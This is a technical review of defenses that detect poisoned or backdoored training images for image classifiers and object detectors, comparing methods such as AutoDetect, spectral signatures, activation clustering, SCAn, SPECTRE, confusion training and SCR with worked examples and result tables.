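Liezenga and colleagues describe AutoDetect as slightly better than TRACE, but the last column isn't a direct comparison. They copied it from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), which introduced TRACE as a way to recognize triggered images by querying a detector that already has a backdoor. According to the paper's supplementary material (2025), TRACE's developers made sure every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. AutoDetect never queries a detector, so its score doesn't depend on whether the poison works.

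FreqDetector is the one method in the TRACE paper that, like AutoDetect, examines only the image. It was developed for classifiers and looks for unusual high-frequency patterns. Against the same type of attack on YOLOv5, its AUROC was 0.438 on COCO and 0.502 on VOC, no better than guessing. The triggers and test procedures differed, but clearly not every pixel check would match AutoDetect's results.

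### Why PAD and PaDiM did worse

Neither of the two rival methods was designed to audit training data. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to find and black out adversarial patches in the images that a trained detector receives. It combines two clues. The first is how well neighboring areas of the image predict each other. One piece of road usually helps to predict the next, but not a patch lying on it. The second is image quality. When PAD recompresses the image at different quality settings, a patch from another source tends to change by a different amount than its surroundings.

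In Jing and colleagues' tests with Faster R-CNN, PAD located all the patches made of noise, 65% to 86% of the printable ones, and 31% to 81% of those designed to look natural. They found the quality clue more useful for digitally inserted patches, and expect the other clue to matter more for patches printed and photographed in real scenes.

PAD's poor result on COCO may have as much to do with the conversion to a single score as with these clues. PAD produces a map of suspicious areas, and Liezenga and colleagues scored each image by the highest value left on the map after some filtering. But PAD first rescales the map for each clue so that its highest value is the same in every image. This helps to show where a patch is most likely to be, but it discards much of the information about whether the image contains one.

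Unlike AutoDetect, PAD needs no clean images, but it is very slow. Liezenga and colleagues ran PAD on only 10% of the COCO images and 25% of the VOC images because the full test would have taken more than a week.

*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) was designed for factory inspection. It uses a pretrained network to describe each small area of an image as a vector, and learns what is normal at each position from images of flawless products. An image's score is its largest distance from normal at any position, adjusted for how much the vectors there usually vary. This works well when every screw or capsule lies in the same place. When Defard and colleagues applied small random rotations and crops to the images, the AUROC for locating defects fell from 0.975 to 0.922.

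Photographs of streets and kitchens vary far more than that. The top left corner might contain sky, a wall or somebody's head, so almost anything there is normal. Three other methods from factory inspection, CFA, EfficientAD and PatchCore, scored about 0.5 on COCO, and Liezenga and colleagues didn't test them further. PatchCore also used more than 100 gigabytes of memory, so they could give it only 5% of the COCO and VOC training images, which may partly explain its failure.

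### Patch size and pattern

AutoDetect works best when the slices are the same size as the patch. These are the AUROC figures on COCO for three of the seven slice sizes that Liezenga and colleagues tried:

| Patch width (pixels) | Slice width 15 | Slice width 25 | Slice width 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| 15 | 0.831 | 0.527 | 0.509 |
| 20 | 0.823 | 0.802 | 0.544 |
| 25 | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.755 |
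| 30 | 0.884 | 0.938 | 0.901 |
| 35 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
| 40 | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.986 |

Averaging explains the steep drop for small patches. A 15-by-15 patch fills 36% of a 25-by-25 slice, so with the errors from the earlier example, the slice would average 0.36 × 30 + 0.64 × 10, or 17.2. Leaves or a fence elsewhere in the picture could easily produce a larger error. The patch then doesn't affect the image's score, and AutoDetect can do no better than guess. Even 10-by-10 slices gave an AUROC of only 0.632 for 15-by-15 patches.

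So the main result of 0.965 depends on the slice size matching the patch size, which a real auditor couldn't ensure without knowing how big the patch is. Performance drops only slightly when the patch is larger than the slice. To cover smaller patches, an owner could run the audit with several slice sizes, but this would cause more false alarms, and the study doesn't test it.

Liezenga and colleagues doubt that very small patches matter, because they may be too small to poison a detector, but their attack results don't really support this. For YOLOv10 at a 30% poisoning rate, the smallest patch had the highest ASR, 39.4%, although it is unclear how much of that was due to the patch.

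Detection also depends on the patch's pattern. A chessboard was the easiest of three patches to detect, followed by the colorful patch from the main test. The hardest was a picture of a banana with a white border, which has little contrast over much of its area. These results suggest that AutoDetect responds largely to sharp contrast and fine detail, which autoencoders tend to blur, rather than to whether a patch is foreign to the image. The study doesn't compare AutoDetect with a simple measure of local contrast, which would show how much the autoencoder adds.

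### Using it on a real dataset

A test in which half of the images are poisoned is a poor guide to how many false alarms an owner would face. Cheng and colleagues, for example, put patches of noise on hair dryers in about 190 of COCO's 118,000 training images. An accuracy of 95% on the half-poisoned test is consistent with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. If AutoDetect had the same rates on this attack, it would flag about 180 poisoned images and 5,900 clean ones, so only 3% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

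Sorting the flagged images might be easier than it sounds, because AutoDetect also shows which slice caused the alarm. A reviewer could cut out the worst slice of each flagged image and compare the 6,000 small squares side by side. A repeated patch would stand out because ordinary false alarms would vary in content. This is an inference from how the tool works, and Liezenga and colleagues didn't try it.

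The owner also needs some clean images from the dataset under review to learn the normal range of errors. For MilCivVeh, 99 were enough, and the researchers point out that a person can check that many by hand. The check is necessary because, at a poisoning rate of 30%, a random 99 images would include about 30 poisoned ones, which would make large errors look normal.

All these results concern finding patches in test images. Liezenga and colleagues leave it to future work to remove flagged images from a poisoned training set and train a new detector on the rest. The results therefore don't show how often the images AutoDetect misses would be enough to teach the new detector the backdoor.

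### Triggers it would probably miss

Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect only on digitally pasted patches. They say its performance on physical patches is still unknown, and they expect it to do poorly on attacks that don't use a patch.

AutoDetect's clearest gap is poison that consists only of altered labels. AutoDetect never reads the annotations, so an image gets the same score before and after someone deletes a box. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that changes only labels, and they tested it only on classifiers, but the TRACE paper has since used the disappearance version of that attack on object detectors.

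A natural object should also go undetected. The bear T-shirt looks like thousands of other printed shirts in COCO, so an autoencoder trained on those images should reconstruct it well. The same applies to *TransCAB*'s hidden person, who might not even appear at 320 by 320 pixels. The weaker results for the banana patch suggest this too, though a pasted banana is much cruder than a shirt on a real person.

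Faint patterns spread over the whole image would probably also go undetected, because they add a little error to every slice and barely raise the highest error. If a pattern raised every error in the example by 1, the tank photograph would score 15 instead of 14 and still pass.

Even a strange, clearly visible patch may not cause a large error. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild data far from its training data. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), a paper on medical images, notes that autoencoders become worse at detecting anomalies as they become better at rebuilding images. AutoDetect might therefore find fewer patches with a more powerful autoencoder.

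### Later checks that use only images

Researchers have kept looking for ways to find triggers from images alone, but mostly for classifiers. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger–Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to search a dataset before anyone trains on it. The system learns from examples of known triggers and can then recognize them on kinds of object where it hasn't seen them before, but an owner facing an unknown patch would have no examples to give it. The team tested the system on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, both with one label per image.

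*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) addresses that difficulty more directly by training a patch detector on one patch and testing it on others. But its images come from ImageNet, and its patches are meant to fool a trained classifier, not to poison a training set.

Most recent defenses for object detectors no longer examine the training images. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* inspects a trained detector, and *ODPure* assumes that the defender can't see the training data. No later study seems to have tested an image-only audit on a poisoned detection dataset, so AutoDetect's results remain the main evidence for this approach. Dataset audits more often examine the features that a trained model computes from each image, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

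## Spectral signatures and activation clustering: looking for poison in a model's features

To examine features, an auditor first trains a model on the suspect dataset, including any poison. The model turns each image into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and its last layer picks the class from that vector. The auditor then gathers the vectors of all images with the same label and looks for a second group among them. If an attacker has pasted a patch on 250 photographs of trucks and labeled them "deer", the model has to classify the real deer by their appearance and the trucks by the patch. The two groups may therefore have different features, even though the model labels both "deer".

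Two teams published methods of this kind for image classifiers in November 2018. Neither method needs clean images for comparison or assumes that the trigger looks strange, so a printed T-shirt is in principle no harder to find than a chessboard. Both assume that poisoned samples lie far enough from clean samples of the same class for a fairly simple statistical method to separate them.

### Spectral signatures

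Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image by how far it lies from its class average in one particular direction:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset.
2. Take the features of all images with a given label and subtract their average from each.
3. Find the direction in which these centered features vary most. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, gives it as a vector *v* of length 1.
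4. Score each image by its squared projection onto this direction, ((feature − average) · *v*)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. If the auditor expects at most *n* poisoned images, remove 1.5*n*, which leaves some margin for error.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then train a new classifier from scratch on what remains.

Suppose each feature is a single number, nine clean images in a class have the value 0, and one poisoned image has the value 10. The average is 1. An image's score is its squared distance from that average, so each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned image scores 81.

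Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 small photographs. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on clean data. In their main results with 250 poisoned images, the method removed all of them in four of the eight attacks, where the ASR had been at least 97.9% before removal. In the other four, where it had been 89.8%, 88.8%, 83.3% and 74.2%, the method left 7, 10, 24 and 57 poisoned images, respectively. Even in those four cases, the retrained classifier's ASR was within one percentage point of a clean classifier's.

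So a well-learned backdoor is easier to find with this method but probably harder to find with ObjectLab and similar tools. When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

Even when the method works, it discards many clean images, because it treats every class alike and so removes images from classes that nobody has poisoned. With ten classes and an expected maximum of 500 poisoned images, it discards 7,500 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

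### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class in two and then decide whether either part looks poisoned:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every image. These serve as the features.
2. Group the features by class.
3. Reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. Distances are less informative in thousands of dimensions.
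4. Split each class into two clusters with *k*-means. This algorithm places two centers, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
5. Judge the clusters.

The last step matters because *k*-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge them. The simplest is to compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was less reliable, since two of the ten poisoned classes scored no higher than some clean ones.

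The third, which they found best, is to train another classifier without the suspicious cluster and see how it labels the removed images. Suppose the cluster holds 700 images labeled "speed limit", and the new classifier labels 650 of them as stop signs and 7 as speed limits. The ratio of 7 to 650 is about 0.01, far below the suggested threshold of 1, so the cluster is probably poisoned. In their tests, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

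On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clustering the model's activations sorted 99.97% of images correctly when 10% of each class was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering also made no errors on a set of traffic signs in which stop signs with a sticky note were labeled "speed limit". In that test, 15% or 33% of the target class was poisoned, because smaller amounts did not plant the backdoor.

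Chen and colleagues also worried that the method might separate natural subgroups of a class instead of the poison. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and clustering still found the poison almost perfectly. Tran and colleagues had similar success with a class of "pets" that combined cats and dogs. Chen and colleagues suggest that a classifier doesn't need to distinguish such subgroups once they share a label.

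### Too little poison, or too much

Spectral signatures can find the poison only if it changes the direction of greatest variance. Suppose the clean features of a class have a variance of 1 in some direction, and the poisoned features have the same variance but a mean 5 standard deviations away. If the poisoned samples make up a share *p* of the class, they add *p*(1 − *p*) × 5² to the variance in that direction. The table gives this added variance and the score that a sample at the center of each group would receive if the auditor used that direction.

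| Poisoned share of the class | Added variance | Score, center of poisoned group | Score, center of clean group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 0.035 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| 5% | 1.19 | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| 33% | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Most classes vary naturally in several directions. Some deer, for example, stand in snow and others in grass. Suppose the direction that separates snow from grass has the largest natural variance, 2. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, the total variance along the poison direction is 2.19, so the method picks that direction. At 0.14%, the total is only 1.035, and the method picks the snow and grass direction instead. The poisoned samples are still just as far from the others along the poison direction, but the method no longer points the auditor to it.

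The theory leads to a similar conclusion. Tran and colleagues prove that their score separates the groups almost completely if the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/*p*, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. This means a distance of about 11σ when *p* is 5%, and about 65σ when *p* is 0.14%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method often works at smaller distances.

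Poison can make up a much larger share of one class than of the whole dataset. In a dataset with ten equal classes, an attacker who poisons 1% of all images and gives them the same label makes up about 9% of that class. The poison in the *TransCAB* experiment was 0.14% of the whole dataset. At the same rate in a classifier's training set, it could make up over 1% of one of ten classes.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested defenses against decreasing amounts of poison. They added poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 clean ones, applied each defense, and retrained the classifier. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

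| Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |

Spectral signatures worked with 500 poisoned images but failed with 250, although Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with 250. The two studies used different triggers and classes, so the limit isn't a fixed number. The clustering results may understate how well clustering works, because Hayase and colleagues removed a set number of images at random from the suspicious cluster instead of removing the whole cluster.

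With 125 poisoned images, the backdoor was stronger after filtering than before. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the removal of clean images, which raises the share of poisoned ones. But the filter removed only about 188 images, which could raise that share from 2.4% to at most 2.5%. Random differences between training runs probably account for much of the increase in the backdoor's strength.

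*PiDAn* (2022), a paper on another feature-based defense, also reports poor results for spectral signatures. When the method discarded 15% of the images, it caught less than half of the poisoned images in the object dataset ILSVRC2012 and less than 30% in the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. Discarding images at random would have caught about 15%.

These methods can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned. Tamang (2026) found this with small classifiers in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering caught 92% of the poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate and 96% at 5%. At 10%, it caught none, and spectral signatures had an AUROC of 0.545, hardly better than guessing. The attack success rate was 97.2%, while clean accuracy had dropped only from 77.9% to 76.2%.

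At that rate, the target class held 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images. Tamang had set the clustering tool to ignore any cluster containing more than 35% of its class, since it would otherwise flag something in every clean class. That is probably why it flagged nothing.

Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but the last row of the table of variances suggests a reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it. In the earlier example, if five images have the value 0 and five have the value 10, the average is 5 and all ten score 25. The method finds the right direction, but both groups get the same score. An auditor who plotted the projections without squaring them would see two humps.

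Clustering also produced false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images. It flagged 3.0% of the dataset in one of five training runs, 3.5% in another, and nothing in the other three. An auditor therefore has reason to train more than one model before accusing a supplier.

### SCAn, SPECTRE and Beatrix

Later methods describe normal features more carefully. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can suppress the separation between poisoned and clean features by changing only the training data. Its detection method, SCAn, therefore compares each class with all the others.

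SCAn treats a feature as the sum of an identity, which is the same for every image in a class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes that variations are spread the same way in every class, and estimates this spread from a small set of clean images. For each class, it tests whether two identities fit the features better than one. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, and SCAn flags any class whose value is far above those of the other classes.

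On ordinary patch attacks against GTSRB classifiers, SCAn and activation clustering both detected 95% of the poisoned classes with no false alarms. On data designed to keep the features of poisoned and clean images from separating, activation clustering flagged 77.5% of the clean classes at the same detection rate, while SCAn flagged only 0.15%. The clean images SCAn needs for reference could be as few as 0.3% of the dataset.

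SPECTRE is designed to detect poison when it is scarce. It first reduces the features to fewer dimensions. Then it estimates the average and spread of the clean samples with robust statistics, which a minority of unusual samples can't distort much. It uses these estimates to rescale the features so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the deer example, the variance between snow and grass shrinks from 2 to 1, so it no longer hides the poison. Finally, SPECTRE scores each sample using several high-variance directions instead of one.

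This almost completely removed the backdoor in all three tests in the table. It also worked on poisoned images whose labels looked correct to a human, which is the classifier equivalent of clean-annotation poisoning. In one such test, the class contained 62 poisoned images. SPECTRE removed all 62, activation clustering removed 5, and spectral signatures removed none.

Rescaling still fails when there is too little poison. A share of 0.14% would be seven images in a class of 5,000, and they would raise the variance in their direction from 1 to 1.035. But with 5,000 samples in 60 dimensions, chance alone typically produces a direction with a variance of about 1.2. Hayase and colleagues also gave the method an expected number of poisoned images, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

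*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Beatrix, a method for detecting triggers that vary from image to image. Beatrix does not assume that features follow a normal distribution, and in the paper's tests about 60% of features did not. It measures which channels of the network respond together. Suppose two channels each respond with a value of 1 at two places in an image. In clean images of a class, they respond at the same two places, so multiplying their responses at each place and adding the results gives 2. In a triggered image, they respond at different places, which gives 0, although each channel's average response is unchanged.

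Beatrix computes such sums for every pair of channels, along with versions that emphasize strong responses, and compares them with the medians for about 30 clean images per class. Its F1 score against these varying triggers was 91.1%, while the best earlier method scored 36.9%. But Beatrix was built mainly to screen the images a finished classifier receives, so this score doesn't show how well it would clean a training set. SCAn and Beatrix need a small number of trusted samples, and newer classifier methods make more use of them.

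### What carries over to object detection

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these five methods on a poisoned detection dataset, so we can only infer how well they would work on one.

The closest thing to a test is the traffic-sign experiment by Chen and colleagues. Their images came from video frames with annotated boxes, but they cut out each sign, shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels and trained an ordinary classifier on the cutouts. The owner of a detection dataset could do the same, or could take features from a detector at the position of each box. Either way, each box has to be analyzed separately, because averaging features over the whole picture would mix several classes and dilute the effect of a small trigger.

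Per-box features should work best when the attacker adds or renames boxes. A "person" box around a patch on an empty road probably has very different features from a box around a person. In the *TransCAB* experiment, boxes labeled "dining table" contained a person after resizing, so their features probably also differ greatly from those of real dining tables, as long as the auditor resizes the images in the same way.

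The size of the class matters a great deal, though. If an attacker renames 500 boxes as "person" in a dataset that already has 100,000 such boxes, the poisoned share is 0.5%, which adds only 0.12 to the variance in the earlier example. At the other extreme, Cheng and colleagues put their patch on every hair dryer, so *p* is 1 and *p*(1 − *p*) is zero. The class then has no clean group to compare with, so a method that looks for two groups within it will not find them.

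Disappearance attacks are the hardest case, because the person wearing the trigger has no box and so belongs to no class. The auditor could examine the regions without boxes instead, but there are far too many. If a detector considers 1,000 regions per image, a dataset the size of *TransCAB*'s has 14 million regions, and only about 20 would center on the hidden person. By the same formula, those 20 would add less than 0.0001 to the variance.

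Combining methods might do better. A detector trained on other data could first list the people who seem to lack a box, which would remove nearly all of the background. In the earlier COCO example, the 250 boxes the attacker deleted would make up about 8.5% of the clear omissions, enough to add 1.9 to the variance. The features would have to come from a detector trained on the suspect data, because a clean detector would not have learned to treat the trigger as important. If that detector hadn't learned the backdoor well, as often happened with Faster R-CNN and the bear T-shirt, its features might not reveal the poison.

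Natural variation could also be a bigger problem for detectors than it was for classifiers. A detector has to draw a box around each object as well as name it, so its features need to carry information about size and position that a classifier can ignore. Splitting the "car" class in two might separate large cars from small ones. SCAn's assumption that every class varies in the same way seems reasonable for faces and traffic signs, but less so for street scenes, where a pedestrian can bend or sit and a traffic light can't. Tang and colleagues tested SCAn only on image classification.

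Some recent work on detectors doesn't use features. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* examines the boxes that a detector proposes before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. The method needs a few clean images and a count of each class in the training data, but not the training images. It can therefore indicate that a detector has a backdoor, but it can't identify which training images to remove.

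## Confusion training and SCR: audits that use trusted samples

An auditor who uses spectral signatures or activation clustering trains a model normally on the suspect data, then looks for features that differ from the rest. Qi and colleagues argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, which is the freedom to add data, change labels and even deliberately train a model badly.

Confusion training, introduced in 2022 and published in 2023, does all three. SCR, a method from November 2026, compares every image with trusted images of the same class and does not change the training. Both methods were developed for classifiers and need a small set of images that the attacker has not tampered with.

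### Spoiling a model on purpose

Suppose an attacker has pasted a patch on some photographs of trucks and labeled them "deer". Confusion training tries to make a classifier forget what trucks and deer look like while it still remembers the patch:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset as usual, so that it learns the ordinary classes and any backdoor.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect dataset, with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the trusted images, each with a random wrong label, so a trusted truck might be a "frog" in one step and a "ship" in the next.
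3. Give the wrongly labeled batch more weight. If *A* is the loss on the suspect batch and *B* the loss on the trusted one, training reduces (*A* + (*λ* − 1)*B*)/*λ*. With *λ* = 10, for example, the wrong labels count nine times as much as the suspect ones.
4. Run the resulting model on the suspect dataset and flag every image for which its prediction matches the label.

Step 4 treats a match as suspicious, though it would usually be a good sign. Training on the wrong labels has stopped the model from associating a truck's appearance with the label "truck", so it now gets most ordinary images wrong. But the trusted images never show the patch, so they don't contradict the rule that a patch means "deer".

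The wrong labels have to change at every step. If they were fixed, the model could memorize both them and the suspect dataset, and step 4 would flag everything. Random labels that never include the correct one also push the match rate for clean images below chance (10% with ten classes).

Qi and colleagues repeat the process for several rounds. After each round they drop the images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, so poisoned images make up a growing share of the rest. They then use a test similar to SCAn's to identify the attacker's target class, and flag only images with that label. The trusted images don't need labels, because the model from step 1 can supply them.

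### How well it worked

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on 14 attacks and four datasets, and compared it with 14 other defenses. With 2,000 trusted images, it detected 96% to 100% of the poisoned images in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 0.3% to 3.5%. In nine attacks on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, it detected at least 94.2% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 2.6% of the clean images.

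It had the biggest advantage against attacks designed to keep the features of clean and poisoned images close together. These attacks add the trigger to some images without changing their correct labels, so the trigger alone doesn't determine the class. The table compares an ordinary patch attack with two such attacks, one using patches (Adap-Patch) and one using a faint overlay (Adap-Blend). Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, in percent.

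| Dataset and attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary patch | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 2.5 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 1.1 / 4.5 | 0 / 2.8 | 0 / 2.0 | 77.8 / 2.0 | 96.0 / 2.8 |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 64.7 / 25.4 | 0 / 4.1 | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / 3.7 | 94.2 / 2.6 |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 43.4 / 17.9 | 0 / 6.9 | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / 3.5 | 98.3 / 1.6 |

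When they removed the flagged images and trained a new classifier, the ASR was below 5% for every attack on both datasets.

The method also worked on larger datasets. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, 1% of them poisoned, it caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that clean images are harder to memorize in a large, complicated dataset, which makes the poisoned ones easier to separate. On Ember, a set of 600,000 malware records, the method caught at least 99.8% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones.

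Two further attacks on CIFAR-10 were harder to detect. The true positive rate fell to 86.6% when the trigger moved each class to the next one instead of moving all classes to one, and to 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the image. Results were stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but the method often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, apparently because they are harder to train under such conflicting labels.

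### Rebuilding each image from trusted ones

Natural variation within a class can hide poison from feature-based methods. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing each image's features with a version rebuilt for that image.

The auditor first trains a classifier on the suspect data and uses it to compute features for all suspect and trusted images. For a suspect image with features *h*, SCR then finds the weighted average of trusted features from the same class that comes closest to *h*. If *t*ⱼ stands for the features of trusted image *j*, the weights *a*ⱼ minimize

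‖*h* − Σ *a*ⱼ*t*ⱼ‖² + *λ* Σ *a*ⱼ²

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The second term discourages SCR from relying on just one or two trusted images. Subtracting the rebuilt features from the real ones leaves a residual.

Suppose we ignore the second term and the features are only two numbers, one for snow and one for the attacker's patch. The trusted deer have features (0, 0) and (4, 0). A clean deer in light snow has features (3, 0), which SCR can rebuild exactly from a quarter of the first trusted deer and three quarters of the second, so the residual is (0, 0). A patched truck labeled "deer" has features (1, 5). SCR can get no closer than (1, 0), so the residual is (0, 5). Subtracting the class average, (2, 0), would instead leave (1, 0) for the clean deer and (−1, 5) for the truck, so differences in snow would still be mixed with the patch.

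A large residual doesn't prove poisoning. A clean deer that is lying down will have one if none of the trusted deer is lying down. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals share. It models the residuals *r* of each class as a mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, one centered on zero and the other on an unknown shift *u*:

*p*(*r*) = (1 − *π*) *N*(0, *I*) + *π* *N*(*u*, *I*)

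Here *π* is the share of shifted images. Expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm, estimates *π* and *u* by alternately computing how likely each residual is to belong to the shifted group and updating *π* and *u* using those probabilities.

Next, SCR looks for classes with an unusually large shift by comparing the length of *u* in each class, adjusted for the number of dimensions, with the median over all classes. If the median is 0.10 and classes typically differ from it by 0.01, a class with a length of 0.35 scores (0.35 − 0.10)/0.01 = 25. The default cutoff is 10, so SCR flags this class as suspicious. It keeps every image in the classes it doesn't flag.

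Within a suspicious class, each image's score is the length of its residual in the direction of *u*. The deer in light snow scores 0 and the patched truck scores 5. To set a threshold, SCR rebuilds each trusted image from the other trusted images of its class and scores it in the same way. If 30 trusted images have an average score of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the threshold is

*m* + 2.46 × *s* × √(1 + 1/30), or about *m* + 2.5*s*

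The 2.46 comes from Student's *t* distribution. In theory, only 1% of clean images should score above this threshold.

### SCR's false alarms fall in one class

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of those attacks on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They left out attacks with an ASR of 80% or less, so the results apply to poison that the classifier had learned well. With 30 trusted images per class, SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in every test and averaged more than 99.5% on each dataset. Its false positive rates were 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet. It flagged no images when the datasets contained no poison.

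SCR's false positive rates are calculated over the clean images in every class, which makes them look low. SCR removes images only from suspicious classes, so if it correctly identifies the attacked class, all the false positives are in that class. Each CIFAR-10 class has about a tenth of the clean images, so an overall rate of 1.96% means SCR removes about 20% of the clean images in the attacked class. The same calculation gives about 43% for CIFAR-100 and 46% for Tiny ImageNet, far above the theoretical 1%.

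Another test supports this reading. When Yang and colleagues turned off the class check, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of all clean images. They explain that SCR fits the direction of *u* to the suspect images, so these images tend to score higher in that direction than trusted images, even in a class without poison.

Retraining shows the cost. After SCR had removed the flagged images, the average ASR was below 1% on all three datasets, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of what a perfect removal would have given. But accuracy on the attacked class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than after perfect removal. (Removing the same number of images from each class at random left average ASRs of 60% to 94%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having less data.)

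### Comparison with other methods

Yang and colleagues also ran eight other methods, including several newer ones. *PSBD* (2024) switches off random parts of the trained network and checks whether the predicted class changes, which tends to happen more for clean images than for poisoned ones. *FLARE* (2024) needs no trusted images. It collects unusual activations from all hidden layers and splits the whole dataset into two clusters.

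Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found that weak backdoors are harder to detect. When they used less poison and a fainter trigger, the average AUROC of two older methods fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7. To address this, they train the classifier in a way that strengthens any backdoor, then run an existing detection method. The table lists their version of Beatrix as SAM-Beatrix. Each cell gives the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate, in percent.

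| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| Confusion training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| PSBD | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
| SCAn | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 |
| FLARE | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |

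An owner who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on these averages, because detection rates were often either very high or very low. On CIFAR-10, FLARE caught at least 88% of the poisoned samples in five attacks and at most 7% in the other seven. PSBD caught at least 90% in nine attacks and at most 14% in the other three, all of which left the labels correct.

The comparison isn't entirely even. SPECTRE was told the attacked class and the number of poisoned images, while confusion training had only 300 trusted images for CIFAR-10 instead of 2,000. The smaller trusted set doesn't fully explain confusion training's results. It caught none of the Adap-Blend poison in this comparison, but Qi and colleagues caught 92.7% with the same method and 250 trusted images. The two studies used different amounts of poison, which may be part of the reason. Researchers also tend to get better results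 from their own method than from a rival's, and SCR's figures come from the team that developed it.

### Rare classes, and data without classes

The classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size, but those in detection datasets usually aren't. In COCO, people outnumber hair dryers by far more than 100 to 1. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested how such imbalance affects classifier audits. They made CIFAR-10's largest class 100 times the size of its smallest, and relabeled images from small classes as the largest one. Confusion training then caught none of the poison in seven of ten attacks, and at most 21.6% of it in the other three.

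RPP is designed to avoid this problem by testing images one at a time. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A trigger usually keeps its effect despite the noise, so a very steady prediction is suspicious. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, RPP detected 52% to 100% of the poisoned images, with false positive rates of 3% to 25%.

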